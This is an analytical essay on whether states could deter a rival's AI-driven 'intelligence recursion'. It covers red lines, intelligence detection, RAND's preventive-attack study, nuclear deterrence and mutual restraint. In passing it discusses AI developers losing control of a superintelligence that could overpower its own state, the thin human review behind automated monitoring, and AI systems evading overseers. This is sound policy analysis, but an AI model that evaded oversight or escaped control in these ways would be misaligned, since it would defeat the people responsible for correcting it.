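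A laboratory could approach full automation gradually, first letting its AI systems write code, then run experiments, and later choose which experiments to run. A rival that wanted to object would have to explain why the latest step was worth a crisis when the previous ones weren't. Strategists call this salami slicing, and Abecassis compares it to the incremental moves that have complicated deterrence over Ukraine and Taiwan.

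Drawing the red line earlier, at the ability to automate AI research rather than at its use, creates other problems. AI systems tend to improve at many tasks at once, so a model trained to be better at ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research. A ban on models with that research ability would therefore also restrict better programming models. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and they often make a finished model considerably more capable through further training or better tools. If a laboratory can't tell in advance whether its next model will cross the line, a foreign government has little chance of knowing.

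### The case for a vague red line

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise thresholds. Laws use words such as "reasonable", and people mostly obey them. They cite tax law as one of the few areas that avoid such terms and consider it particularly fragile. Governments could start with an ambiguous line and clarify it through continuing talks about how they would respond to specific developments. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague. The other side would learn very little from a threat to sabotage any project that reaches "AGI".

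Leaving the line vague has some merit, because a precise line is easy to evade. If the rule forbids research with no human involved, a laboratory can get around it by employing somebody to click "approve". A developer that doesn't know exactly where the line is may stay further from it.

But in the examples of successful ambiguity, the event itself would be obvious, even though the response is uncertain. The United States has threatened a nuclear response to cyberattacks on its power grid without saying how much damage would trigger one, but a rival would not need spies to detect a blackout. It is also deliberately unclear about whether it would fight for Taiwan, but everyone would recognise an invasion. With a recursion, the rival may be unsure both where the line is and whether the developer is close to it.

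Courts also decide disputed cases under vague laws and set precedents that everyone can read. A state that accused its rival of recursion would have no such court and would judge the accusation itself. Regular talks could partly make up for this if both sides described their projects honestly.

Ambiguity may therefore make a developer more careful, but it does not help a rival state decide whether the developer has crossed the line.

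### What a rival can see

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues in AI Frontiers that MAIM has an "observability problem". Foreign governments can most easily track chips, data centres and total computing power. But progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data, which leave far fewer traces. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed with much less money and infrastructure than American companies had used for their leading models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

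Arnold gives an example of each kind of mistake. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service and wrongly conclude that it was surging ahead. They might also miss a powerful new model design because it required no unusual purchases. *Superintelligence Strategy* tells states to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves consumers. Arnold doubts that either government could make that distinction accurately and in time.

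Recursion is particularly hard to detect from outside. It differs from assisted research in who decides what to do next, and a rival can learn that only from people or records inside the project.

Spying might show a rival how close a laboratory is to superintelligence, but the laboratory's owner can't easily tell a spy who is monitoring its progress from one who is stealing its research. Better espionage may therefore lead to tighter security, which leaves the rival with less information. A leading state could also spread false information to make its project look less advanced, which Arnold thinks would be rational for a state trying to avoid sabotage.

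Arnold considers American laboratories easier to penetrate than Chinese ones, which have close ties to their government and operate in a country with few limits on counterintelligence. If the United States were approaching a recursion, China might therefore have a fair chance of finding out, although it would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories, some with several sites. Many Chinese companies release their models openly, which helps outsiders judge finished products.

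Others share Arnold's doubts. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions what it describes as a common assumption, that great powers will follow each other's progress well enough to identify the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives. It considers the weakness of this assumption one of the most obvious limits of the nuclear analogy.

### How long the window stays open

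Hendrycks and Khoja write that Abecassis thinks a recursion could happen in as little as days to weeks, and they reply that most projections range from months to years. But Abecassis gives no figure in the essay, and writes only that some people find it plausible that a recursion could go too fast for rivals to identify it and respond. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "fast takeoff", which would take minutes, hours or days. All these figures are forecasts, because nobody has seen a recursion.

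The length of the recursion matters less to a rival than the time left when the rival discovers it. Suppose that a recursion would take six months to produce superintelligence, that spies would need two months to discover it, and that leaders would need another month to check the report and agree on a response. The rival would then have three months to act, and starting with mild measures, as the proposed escalation ladder does, would use up some of that time. If the recursion took only three weeks, it would be over before the spies reported it.

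A rival's intelligence reports would also go out of date quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing a decade of research in a year. At that rate, each month of recursion would produce ten months of ordinary progress, more than the average gap between American and Chinese models. A rival acting on a two-month-old report would be missing about 20 months of ordinary progress.

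Abecassis argues that even a slow recursion leaves too little margin, because deployment is about the latest point at which anyone could draw a line. The step from acceptable use, such as autonomous programming, to a decisive weapon may be very short. He would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that the same inspections could support earlier limits, with a wider safety margin, if recursion proved too close to superintelligence.

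Earlier lines are easier to monitor because chip factories and data centres are large. But they are harder to defend politically, because a state would be threatening force over facilities that also support its rival's banking and medical research, years before anyone could show that they were dangerous. Abecassis accepts that his approach would delay other benefits of advanced AI.

A window of many months may also help a rival less than it seems to, because leaders who believe they have plenty of time can keep putting off a decision by asking for another report.

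### An alarm that is usually wrong

An example with invented numbers shows how these problems combine. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival has begun a recursion. It has a warning signal, perhaps a source inside the laboratory whose reports it compares with the site's power use. The signal goes off 80 percent of the time if a recursion has begun and 10 percent of the time if none has. In 1,000 such situations, the results would be as follows.

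| | Signal | No signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recursion** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **No recursion** | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **Total** | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The signal goes off 135 times and is right in 40 of them, so the chance of a recursion after an alarm is 40/135, or about 30 percent. That is about six times the chance before the alarm, but the alarm is still probably false because real recursions are rare in this example and activity that looks like one is common.

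Governments that read these odds correctly could still reach opposite decisions. If an attack would certainly stop the project, and would do the attacker the same harm whether or not the suspicion was correct, then attacking is worthwhile when the harm from a rival's recursion would be more than about 3.4 times the harm from the attack (135/40). Leaders who think a foreign superintelligence would be twice as bad as the resulting war will therefore wait, and in 40 of the 135 cases they will let a real recursion continue. Those who think it would be ten times as bad will attack, and in 95 of the 135 cases they will start a conflict when no recursion was under way. If the attack had only an even chance of working, the harm from the recursion would have to be almost seven times the harm from the attack.

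The answer also depends heavily on what the government believed beforehand. After the same alarm, a government that had put the chance at 1 percent would raise its estimate only to about 7 percent, while one that had put it at 20 percent would raise it to 67 percent. Officials who have always considered superintelligence a fantasy and officials who have feared it for years could therefore read the same report and recommend opposite policies.

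A second signal of the same quality would raise the chance of a recursion from 30 percent to 77 percent if it also went off, and lower it to about 9 percent if it did not. These figures hold only if the two signals are independent, which they would not be if two agencies relied on the same informant. The dispute over weeks and months matters so much because a second signal takes time to collect. A government with months to spare can wait for confirmation, but one with only weeks may have to decide while the chance is still 30 percent.

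A rival needs much less certainty to take measures with small downsides. If a covert operation would work, and its downside were only a hundredth of the harm it prevented, it would be worth mounting even when the signal had not appeared, since a little over 1 percent of those cases are real recursions. On this reasoning, rivals would interfere constantly at a low level and very rarely attack openly.

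It also leaves out how the leading state would respond. That state can make the same calculation, and it knows that a false alarm could lead to an attack. Arnold describes a spiral in which each government reasons that its rival will strike if it suspects a breakthrough, and therefore considers striking first. A state might then attack because it feared that its rival believed a recursion had begun, even if it did not believe so itself.

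### What outsiders could see in 2026

Developers have begun to publish some of the information a rival would want. In September 2026 Anthropic released an index of how much of its AI research its model, Claude, performs. Mint reports that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI collaborates by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises.

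Anthropic rated 26 percent of its AI research and development at the "leads" level in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at "collaborates" or above, and none of the work it measured had reached AL5. Raj writes in *AI is now building AI* that the company's stated purpose for the figures was to show how close the industry was to a model that builds its successor on its own. But Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* notes that Anthropic didn't say how close its current systems were.

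The proposed red line falls between AL4 and AL5 on this scale, and the difference between them is human supervision. A rival would find it hard to judge how much supervision there was. Anthropic says that automated monitors check every action its agents take. One of its systems flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. These figures cover safety monitoring, not the direction of research, but they suggest that few people may be watching closely even when humans are formally in charge.

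The percentages are also a poor guide to speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was producing a lot of code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent it would be ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. Real research is messier, and Anthropic's index doesn't measure time. Still, these figures suggest that most of the acceleration could come during the last few percentage points, when a published index would barely change.

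Public tests can't fill the gap either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. Useful evidence might include how researchers divide their time, or how often AI systems evade their overseers. A company would have to choose to release this evidence, and could stop at any time.

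Independent checks of the index were still limited. Anthropic based it on its own records, including workplace messages on Slack. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company planned to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own staff. Until those evaluators finish their work, a Chinese analyst could suspect that the company has overstated the figure to impress investors or understated it to avoid alarming Beijing.

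In an earlier review, METR (2026), an organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, examined what Anthropic's February report said about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had concluded that the risk from its models was very low, because its best model at the time couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers. METR found that the report did not adequately support this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the model had outgrown most of the autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it fully. If METR is right about that, a red line at full automation could come after much of the danger it is supposed to prevent.

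Experts read the same signs differently. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems are increasingly integral to research at the leading companies, and that some observers take this as evidence that full automation is coming. Yudkowsky would have predicted the political response in September 2026. An Anthropic employee resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. President Trump called the fears "a hoax". With the heads of the industry raising the alarm, nobody had to worry about looking foolish for doing the same, but the danger still hadn't become common knowledge.

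### Whether speed would make this safer

If the uncertain period is so dangerous, it might be better to get through it quickly. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views on this. In her chapter, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when states know that something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. She thinks a faster, more transparent race could be more stable than a slow, opaque one.

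Kreps's argument starts from the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in 1978. When states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, the steps each takes to protect itself frighten the others, and they respond in kind. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI could be worse, because there are no missiles to count and because private companies might provoke a crisis that neither government intended.

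She also expects AGI to help. It could simulate a crisis and show leaders how a rival was likely to interpret a blockade or sanctions. If rival governments used compatible simulations, they might at least start from similar forecasts. She acknowledges that such systems could reproduce their makers' mistakes and governments might trust them too much.

The strongest form of her point about time is that a long period of uncertainty gives governments many more opportunities to make a terrible mistake, as the earlier illustration can show. Suppose a government reviews its rival's project every three months, and each review has a 10 percent chance of producing a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 57 percent over two years and 99 percent over ten.

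But transparency can help more than speed. If better information cut the chance of a false alarm to 1 percent per review, the chance of at least one over ten years would be 33 percent, which is lower than the chance over two years without that information. An alarm would also be stronger evidence of a recursion, raising the same starting belief of 5 percent to 81 percent instead of 30. These figures are as arbitrary as the earlier ones, but they show that the two halves of Kreps's proposal can be separated, and that transparency might be worth having even in a slow race.

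Miles Brundage, formerly a policy lead at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger. Companies cut corners when they compete, and he notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies saying they might relax their safeguards if others did. Outside testers who once might have had months with a new model were getting days or weeks. The editors observe that the disagreement may depend on whether competition also makes states less open. If it does, a faster race would make the period of uncertainty shorter and more opaque.

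Kreps's case also depends on her expectation that full AGI will take another 15 to 30 years and her assumption that governments will be able to see test results and the scale of training. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task that people do on a computer, better and more cheaply than people do. If he is closer to the truth, the uncertain period will be short even if nobody hurries. A rival that fears recursion would still be uncertain after AGI arrived, because it would have to find out whether the leader was using its new system to build a successor.

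Kreps recognises that states face a prisoner's dilemma over openness, since a state that discloses its progress loses out if its rival keeps quiet. She suggests small, verifiable steps, such as tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring energy use. These measures would show how much computing a project was doing, but not whether people were still directing the research.

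## When leaders would choose to attack: RAND's study of preventive war over AI

A government that was certain its rival had begun an intelligence recursion would still have to decide whether stopping it was worth a fight. Burdette and Demelash (2025) studied that decision in a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked how rapid progress towards AGI would affect relations between states, leaving technical forecasts aside. They examined three scenarios in which the pressure to strike early might lead to war and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

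The later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same two findings but refers to preventive attacks instead of preventive wars. The new wording is more exact, because a state can choose to attack, but whether a war follows depends heavily on how the victim responds.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals, places RAND's estimate at the low end of the published range and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's at the high end.

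### Four variables

RAND's researchers expect preventive attacks mainly when a state foresees a large shift in power that will leave it exposed to a hostile rival, and believes that force is a cost-effective way to prevent its decline. This is the commitment problem with the cost of fighting added. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the study's four variables:

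1. **The expected shift in the balance of power.** The risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect it to do so quickly and to give the first state a lasting lead. Clark adds that if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a trailing state may feel that it has time to catch up.
2. **How well preventive action would work.** This depends on how developers build AGI. If they need enormous amounts of computing power, an attacker may have only a few critical sites to hit. RAND therefore recommends dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity.
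3. **What preventive action would cost.** The largest possible cost is a general war, which could bring the same ruin that the attacker was trying to avoid.
4. **Whether conflict seems inevitable anyway.** Conflict here includes excessive demands from a rival that has grown stronger, as well as armed attack. The answer depends less on AI than on how the two governments already see each other.

Leaders would have to hold four beliefs before they "might roll the iron dice", in RAND's phrase, and attack. They would have to believe that AGI will shift power decisively and irrevocably, that the shift will leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, that force can prevent this, and that they can use force without starting a general war. If these beliefs were independent and each had a 50 percent chance of being held, a leader would hold all four about 6 percent of the time.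 But they are probably not independent, because a leader who already thinks the worst of a rival will more easily believe the worst about its technology.

### A worked illustration

A simple inequality can combine these variables. It is an illustration, not RAND's own model, and its numbers are invented. An attack pays when

*b* × *s* × *L* > *e* × *W*

Here *b* is how strongly the attacker believes that the rival's success means domination, *s* is the chance that the attack works, and *L* is the loss a successful attack would avert. *e* is the chance that the attack escalates to war, and *W* is the loss from that war.

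Let *s* be 0.5, *e* be 0.1, and *L* and *W* both be 100. Leaders who put *b* at 0.1 expect an attack to avert a loss of 5 but cause a loss of 10, so they hold back. If they put *b* at 0.6, they expect an attack to avert a loss of 30 and still cause a loss of 10, so they attack. They choose to attack whenever they put *b* above 0.2.

This threshold is low mainly because the example assumes that only one attack in ten would escalate. If the chance of escalation were 40 percent, *b* would have to be above 0.8. At 50 percent, leaders would not attack even if they were certain the rival would succeed. The example also treats war as no worse than domination. If war were three times as bad, the threshold would rise from 0.2 to 0.6.

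A belief that conflict is inevitable can instead favour an attack. Suppose that *b* is 0.5 and that an attack carries a 30 percent chance of war. The attack would avert a loss of 25 but add a loss of 30, so it isn't worthwhile. But if leaders think there is a 20 percent chance of war even if they do nothing, the attack adds only ten percentage points to that risk. The added loss is then 10, and the attack becomes worthwhile. An unrelated crisis that makes leaders expect war could therefore make an attack on data centres more likely.

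Patell and Guest list three doubts that could keep *b* low. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, or that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If a government thought each of these claims was 60 percent likely to be true, its combined belief would be about 0.22, just high enough for it to attack in the original example. The second claim is partly for intelligence services to judge. If their only evidence were an alarm with a 30 percent chance of being right, as in the earlier illustration, the combined belief would fall to about 0.11, too low for the government to attack.

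Patell and Guest add that a rival might expect any American advantage to be temporary, which would reduce *L*.

### Delay and covert sabotage

The calculation so far assumes that a successful attack removes the danger for good. If developers can rebuild, the attack only delays them, and the value of the delay depends on what the attacker can do with it. Suppose the delay has a one in four chance of letting the attacker catch up or secure an agreement. The attack then averts only a quarter of *L*, while the risk of war stays the same.

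Covert sabotage reduces that risk, because the victim may not know who was responsible and can choose to keep quiet if it does know. Kreps and colleagues, drawing on a chapter by the RAND strategist Karl Mueller in their edited collection, write that a large physical strike would be obvious, but cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations could stay hidden. This makes it harder for a potential victim to deter them by threatening retaliation.

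In the table below, *s* is still 0.5 and the chance of escalation is 10 percent for an open attack and 1 percent for a covert one.

| | Loss averted if *b* = 0.1 | Loss averted if *b* = 0.6 | Expected cost of war | Pays when *b* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open attack that ends the project** | 5 | 30 | 10 | 0.2 |
| **Open attack that only buys delay** | 1.25 | 7.5 | 10 | 0.8 |
| **Covert sabotage that only buys delay** | 1.25 | 7.5 | 1 | 0.08 |

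An open attack that only causes a delay fails the test even if leaders think domination is more likely than not, but covert sabotage passes even if they think domination is quite unlikely.

Repeating either option raises the chance of war. If each open attack has a 10 percent chance of escalating to war, three attacks have a 27 percent chance of causing one. Twenty covert operations at 1 percent each have an 18 percent chance. The risk of each covert operation also probably grows with repetition, because a victim that keeps finding faults in its data centres will start looking for a culprit.

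Mueller sorts the ways of averting an attack into protection, threats of retaliation, and reassurance. In the inequality, protection lowers *s*, threats raise *e* and *W*, and reassurance lowers *b*. But these can work against each other. Suppose a rival puts *b* at 0.3, so that attacking would avert a loss of 15 but bring a loss of 10. If the leader halves *s* by hardening its data centres, the attack averts only 7.5 and is no longer worthwhile. But if the rival reads the hardening as preparation for a bid for dominance and raises *b* to 0.5, the attack averts 12.5 and is worthwhile again. Hardening also takes time, and a rival that sees its chance disappearing may attack before the work is finished.

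### Attacks by the leader

RAND's finding about monopolies suggests that the state most likely to attack may be one that already has AGI and sees another about to get it. Most discussion of trailing states overlooks this danger.

The inequality suggests some reasons. The leader has watched its own system work, so it can more easily believe that a rival's would be powerful too. Its system may also help it find and disable the rival's project, or limit the damage from retaliation. But the leader has less to lose if the rival succeeds, because parity is much less bad than being dominated. To attack, it would have to believe that parity was dangerous, perhaps because the rival might overtake it or lose control of its own system.

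If this is right, a trailing state can be in danger even if it doesn't intend to attack anyone. It is safest when it is too far behind to pose a threat or has already caught up, and most likely to be attacked just before it catches up. So it would have good reason to hide its progress, which would make its intentions harder to judge.

Private companies don't necessarily make this easier. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, and Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers saw the company's achievements as a sign of American state power. Beijing might therefore blame Washington for a breakthrough that the US government neither ordered nor controlled.

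### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive superintelligence

The value of *b* depends largely on whether superintelligence would let a state dominate a nuclear-armed rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks it would. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his view that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents", and that the leading state could destroy a rival's military power without significant casualties.

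Fearon argues the opposite in his chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons changed war because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 2 percent of China's population, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. So an AI-driven economic boom or a superb fleet of drones would not let a leading state march safely into a nuclear-armed rival's capital.

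AI could change this only if it let a country destroy all of its rival's weapons in a first strike, or gave it a nearly perfect defence against the ones that survived. Fearon thinks both are unlikely.

A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. A superintelligence might estimate the chance of success, but its owner would have no good way to check the estimate. The defender could also add decoys or move its forces at random. Fearon relays a suggestion that if submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, Russia could put its missile submarines in Lake Baikal and China could put its own in Lake Qinghai. A cyberattack would probably disable the command system only temporarily, so the attacker would still have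 to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

A state could get around even a perfect missile shield by sending nuclear weapons by undersea drone or smuggling small ones into its enemy's cities. Russia's worries about American missile defence already seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range.

Fearon applies the same reasoning to blackmail. He compares a conventional conflict to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which states bid by accepting more risk. A weaker state defending its survival may be willing to accept more risk than a stronger one that only wants to dominate it.

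Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of conventional war. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a gamble that could have left the German army encircled. A highly intelligent machine might find the best available gamble, but that gamble could still fail. In Ukraine, each advance in drones has led to countermeasures, some as simple as netting. Military victory also may not bring political control. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted.

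These arguments are strongest against the possibility of a sudden, safe disarming attack. They are less conclusive about whether a rival could build its countermeasures before the leader exploits a breakthrough. An intelligence recursion might leave the rival little time, although the leader would also need time to turn new ideas into weapons. Air gaps and decoys don't require superintelligence, so a worried state could start on them now. Other countermeasures, particularly nuclear devices hidden in foreign cities, would be frightening in themselves, and Fearon accepts that efforts to restore deterrence could create new dangers.

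He also accepts that his argument would fail against highly effective mind control, which he considers fanciful. He takes no position on AI systems that threaten states by acting on their own. This is a large exception, because a government that fears loss of control over AI might agree with everything he says about deterrence and still find a rival's project intolerable.

Fearon thinks sensible planning becomes impossible if people assume that superintelligence could do anything physics allows. On that premise, he writes, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on superintelligence everywhere at once, by force if necessary. He means this as a criticism of the premise, but leaders who accept it might come to favor that policy.

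If Fearon is right, national leaders have little to gain from an attack and a great deal to lose. But if they don't agree with him, they may start a nuclear war to prevent a danger that didn't exist. The belief that their deterrent will soon fail is especially dangerous, because it gives them reason to attack while the deterrent still protects them from retaliation by the country leading in AI.

### Disbelief and what could end it

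Rendall and colleagues objected in October 2026 that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence because nobody can define it well. They argue that a threat that is hard to conceive of isn't necessarily improbable, and give viruses before modern medicine as an example. This is a good reason not to set *b* at zero, but it doesn't help in choosing between 0.1 and 0.6, and it doesn't address Fearon's specific points about submarines and decoys.

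They disagree less about the immediate risk of war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either superpower would start a preventive war over AI now. Leaders have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless.

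They don't think this restraint is secure. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this is especially likely if it became clear that the rival's leading AI systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI improves AI. In the illustration, such a discovery could raise *b* from 0.1 to 0.6 in a few weeks, without any change in the military balance.

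But foreign governments may recognise the explosion only from its results, such as a run of discoveries that no human laboratory could have made, and by then the leading nation might be much harder to stop. Belief would then rise as the chance of success fell. Suppose that early on *b* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.5, so an attack would avert only 5 at a cost of 10. Late in the process, *b* is 0.9 but *s* is 0.1, so an attack would avert 9, still less than the cost. In between, with *b* at 0.5 and *s* at 0.3, it would avert 15, more than the cost. The most dangerous period may therefore come before the evidence is conclusive.

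Taiwan could make that period worse. The island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status already raises fears of war between the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

A separate RAND study of preventive action, *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race towards AGI"), says that uncertainty may make the pressure to act especially powerful, or may discourage leaders from taking great risks while the size and nearness of the danger are unclear. Under the inequality, a leader who thought *b* was equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7 would act on the average of 0.4 and attack, but a real leader might well wait to find out which value was right.

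### The dilemma of informing leaders

Clark concludes from RAND's study that if disbelief is part of what prevents an attack, people who explain the power of AI to governments may be making one more likely. Experts can inform leaders thoroughly about powerful AI, or mostly avoid the subject and hope that the machines bring stability when they arrive. He notes that most people would call it crazy to keep leaders uninformed, but he doesn't think that settles the question.

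Silence also has risks, because a government that first took superintelligence seriously during a crisis would have had no time to question the claims, prepare its forces or open talks. It is probably too late for silence anyway. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a congressional commission on China proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. A Chinese official who took such statements literally could conclude that AI would bring dominance and that the United States intended to achieve it.

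The content of what leaders hear about AI may matter more than the amount. A briefing that covers only the power of AI raises *b*, while one that also includes Fearon's account of nuclear deterrence may lower it again. Weisiger thinks military AI will destabilise politics only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about its immediate impact. The effect of warnings about loss of control is harder to predict, because that fear strengthens the case for both restraint and sabotage.

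Planning for intervention doesn't require extreme beliefs about AGI. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the American security think tank CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance and is not yet the main goal of China's AI community. It still advises Washington to hold an exercise on when and how the US might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The exercise might show American officials how badly an attack could go, but if Chinese officials learned of it, they might take it as evidence that an attack was coming.

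## The argument that rivals would cooperate on safety assurances

In November 2024 the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. A month later Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. If they are right, governments that understood superintelligence would prefer mutual restraint, and their main task would be to convince each other that they meant it.

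### Why the reasons to race are also reasons not to

Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions that advocates of racing need, and ask what else follows from them. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are fairly rational, care most about their own survival, and understand what superintelligence could do. Katzke and Futerman take no position on when superintelligence will arrive or how likely its developers are to lose control of it.

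The assumption of a decisive advantage requires AI to cause a sudden leap in military power, large enough to overcome nuclear deterrence. If AI improved military power only gradually, rivals could keep up, or see the danger coming and interfere.

On these assumptions, a race could easily lead to war. A rival that understood the American project would see it as a threat to its survival, and might gamble on a limited attack before the Americans finished. The United States would be safe from attack if the rival hadn't noticed how important superintelligence is, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to hide the project, but even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but a contest that close would leave no time for safety. If the rival could steal the research, racing would gain the United States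 little. Security good enough to prevent theft would give the rival more reason to use force.

The same assumptions make loss of control more dangerous. A system that could overpower every foreign army could also overpower the army of the state that built it. And if its abilities increased suddenly, developers would have little time to replace safety methods that had worked only on weaker systems.

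Even a controllable superintelligence could destroy the democracy that the race was meant to protect. The few people in charge of it, whether in a company or in the security services, would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. Katzke and Futerman think that this would make a coup far more likely and that a hurried, secret programme would leave little room for democratic oversight.

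This last danger is real, but it may not restrain the people who decide. A president or party leader who expected to control the system personally might welcome the extra power, but would have good reason to worry if a company or a rival faction seemed likely to control it.

The argument also doesn't fully apply to the commission's proposal, which was to develop AGI. Katzke and Futerman write that the benefits of AGI might come from its gradual spread through the economy, which would give nobody a decisive advantage. Their criticism applies if the programme is meant to continue to superintelligence, or if its supporters expect AGI itself to bring dominance. They don't object to the United States seeking a general technological lead over China, which they described as the dominant aim in American politics at the time.

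### From preferring restraint to practising it

Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table matches this description only if the column player's payoff comes first.)

If a state's confidence that its rival will hold back is *t*, restraint is worth 10*t* and racing is worth 2*t* + (1 − *t*). Restraint is better when *t* is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. It would give each state more confidence in the other without changing the payoffs, and that confidence could grow as both kept the agreement.

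The threshold is low because a state gains little by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, both states would still prefer mutual restraint, but each would need to be more than 50 percent confident that the other would show restraint. If racing alone were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

In another of their examples, a country needs much more confidence that its rival will hold back. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. A government that cares only about survival will go ahead, because 10 percent is less than 20. It will hold back only if it is more than 90 percent confident that China will do the same.

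The danger of war can reverse the decision. If going ahead also brought an independent 15 percent chance of a ruinous war, the total chance of disaster would be 23.5 percent, and restraint would be safer. Verification could also reverse it, by cutting the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20 percent to 5. So even if superintelligence is assumed to be decisive, it doesn't follow that states will hold back. That also depends on how likely each disaster is, which governments may disagree about.

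A state that cheated in secret might also avoid some of the dangers of an open race. A rival that suspected nothing would have no reason to attack, and without a competitor the cheat could spend longer on safety. Katzke and Futerman reply that a project to build superintelligence would be extremely hard to hide because it would need enormous data centres. If they are wrong, secret cheating could be worth much more than the 2 points in their table, and verification would have to be much better than they suggest.

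They also assume that both governments are well informed. Restraint is much harder to reach if only one fears losing control. Katzke and Futerman say it would be enough for each state to show that it was reliably rational, but they don't explain how a state could prove this to an adversary.

### What an assurance would have to contain

A useful assurance must cover what each side will build, how the other can check, and what happens if either cheats. Both states would have to accept the same limits, and the trailing state would have to promise not to attack projects that respected them. They would also have to deal with third countries, or the next-best developer could overtake them both.

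Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) set out a detailed version of such terms in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence before AI can automate AI research. The halt would last, possibly for decades, until developers can build superintelligence safely.

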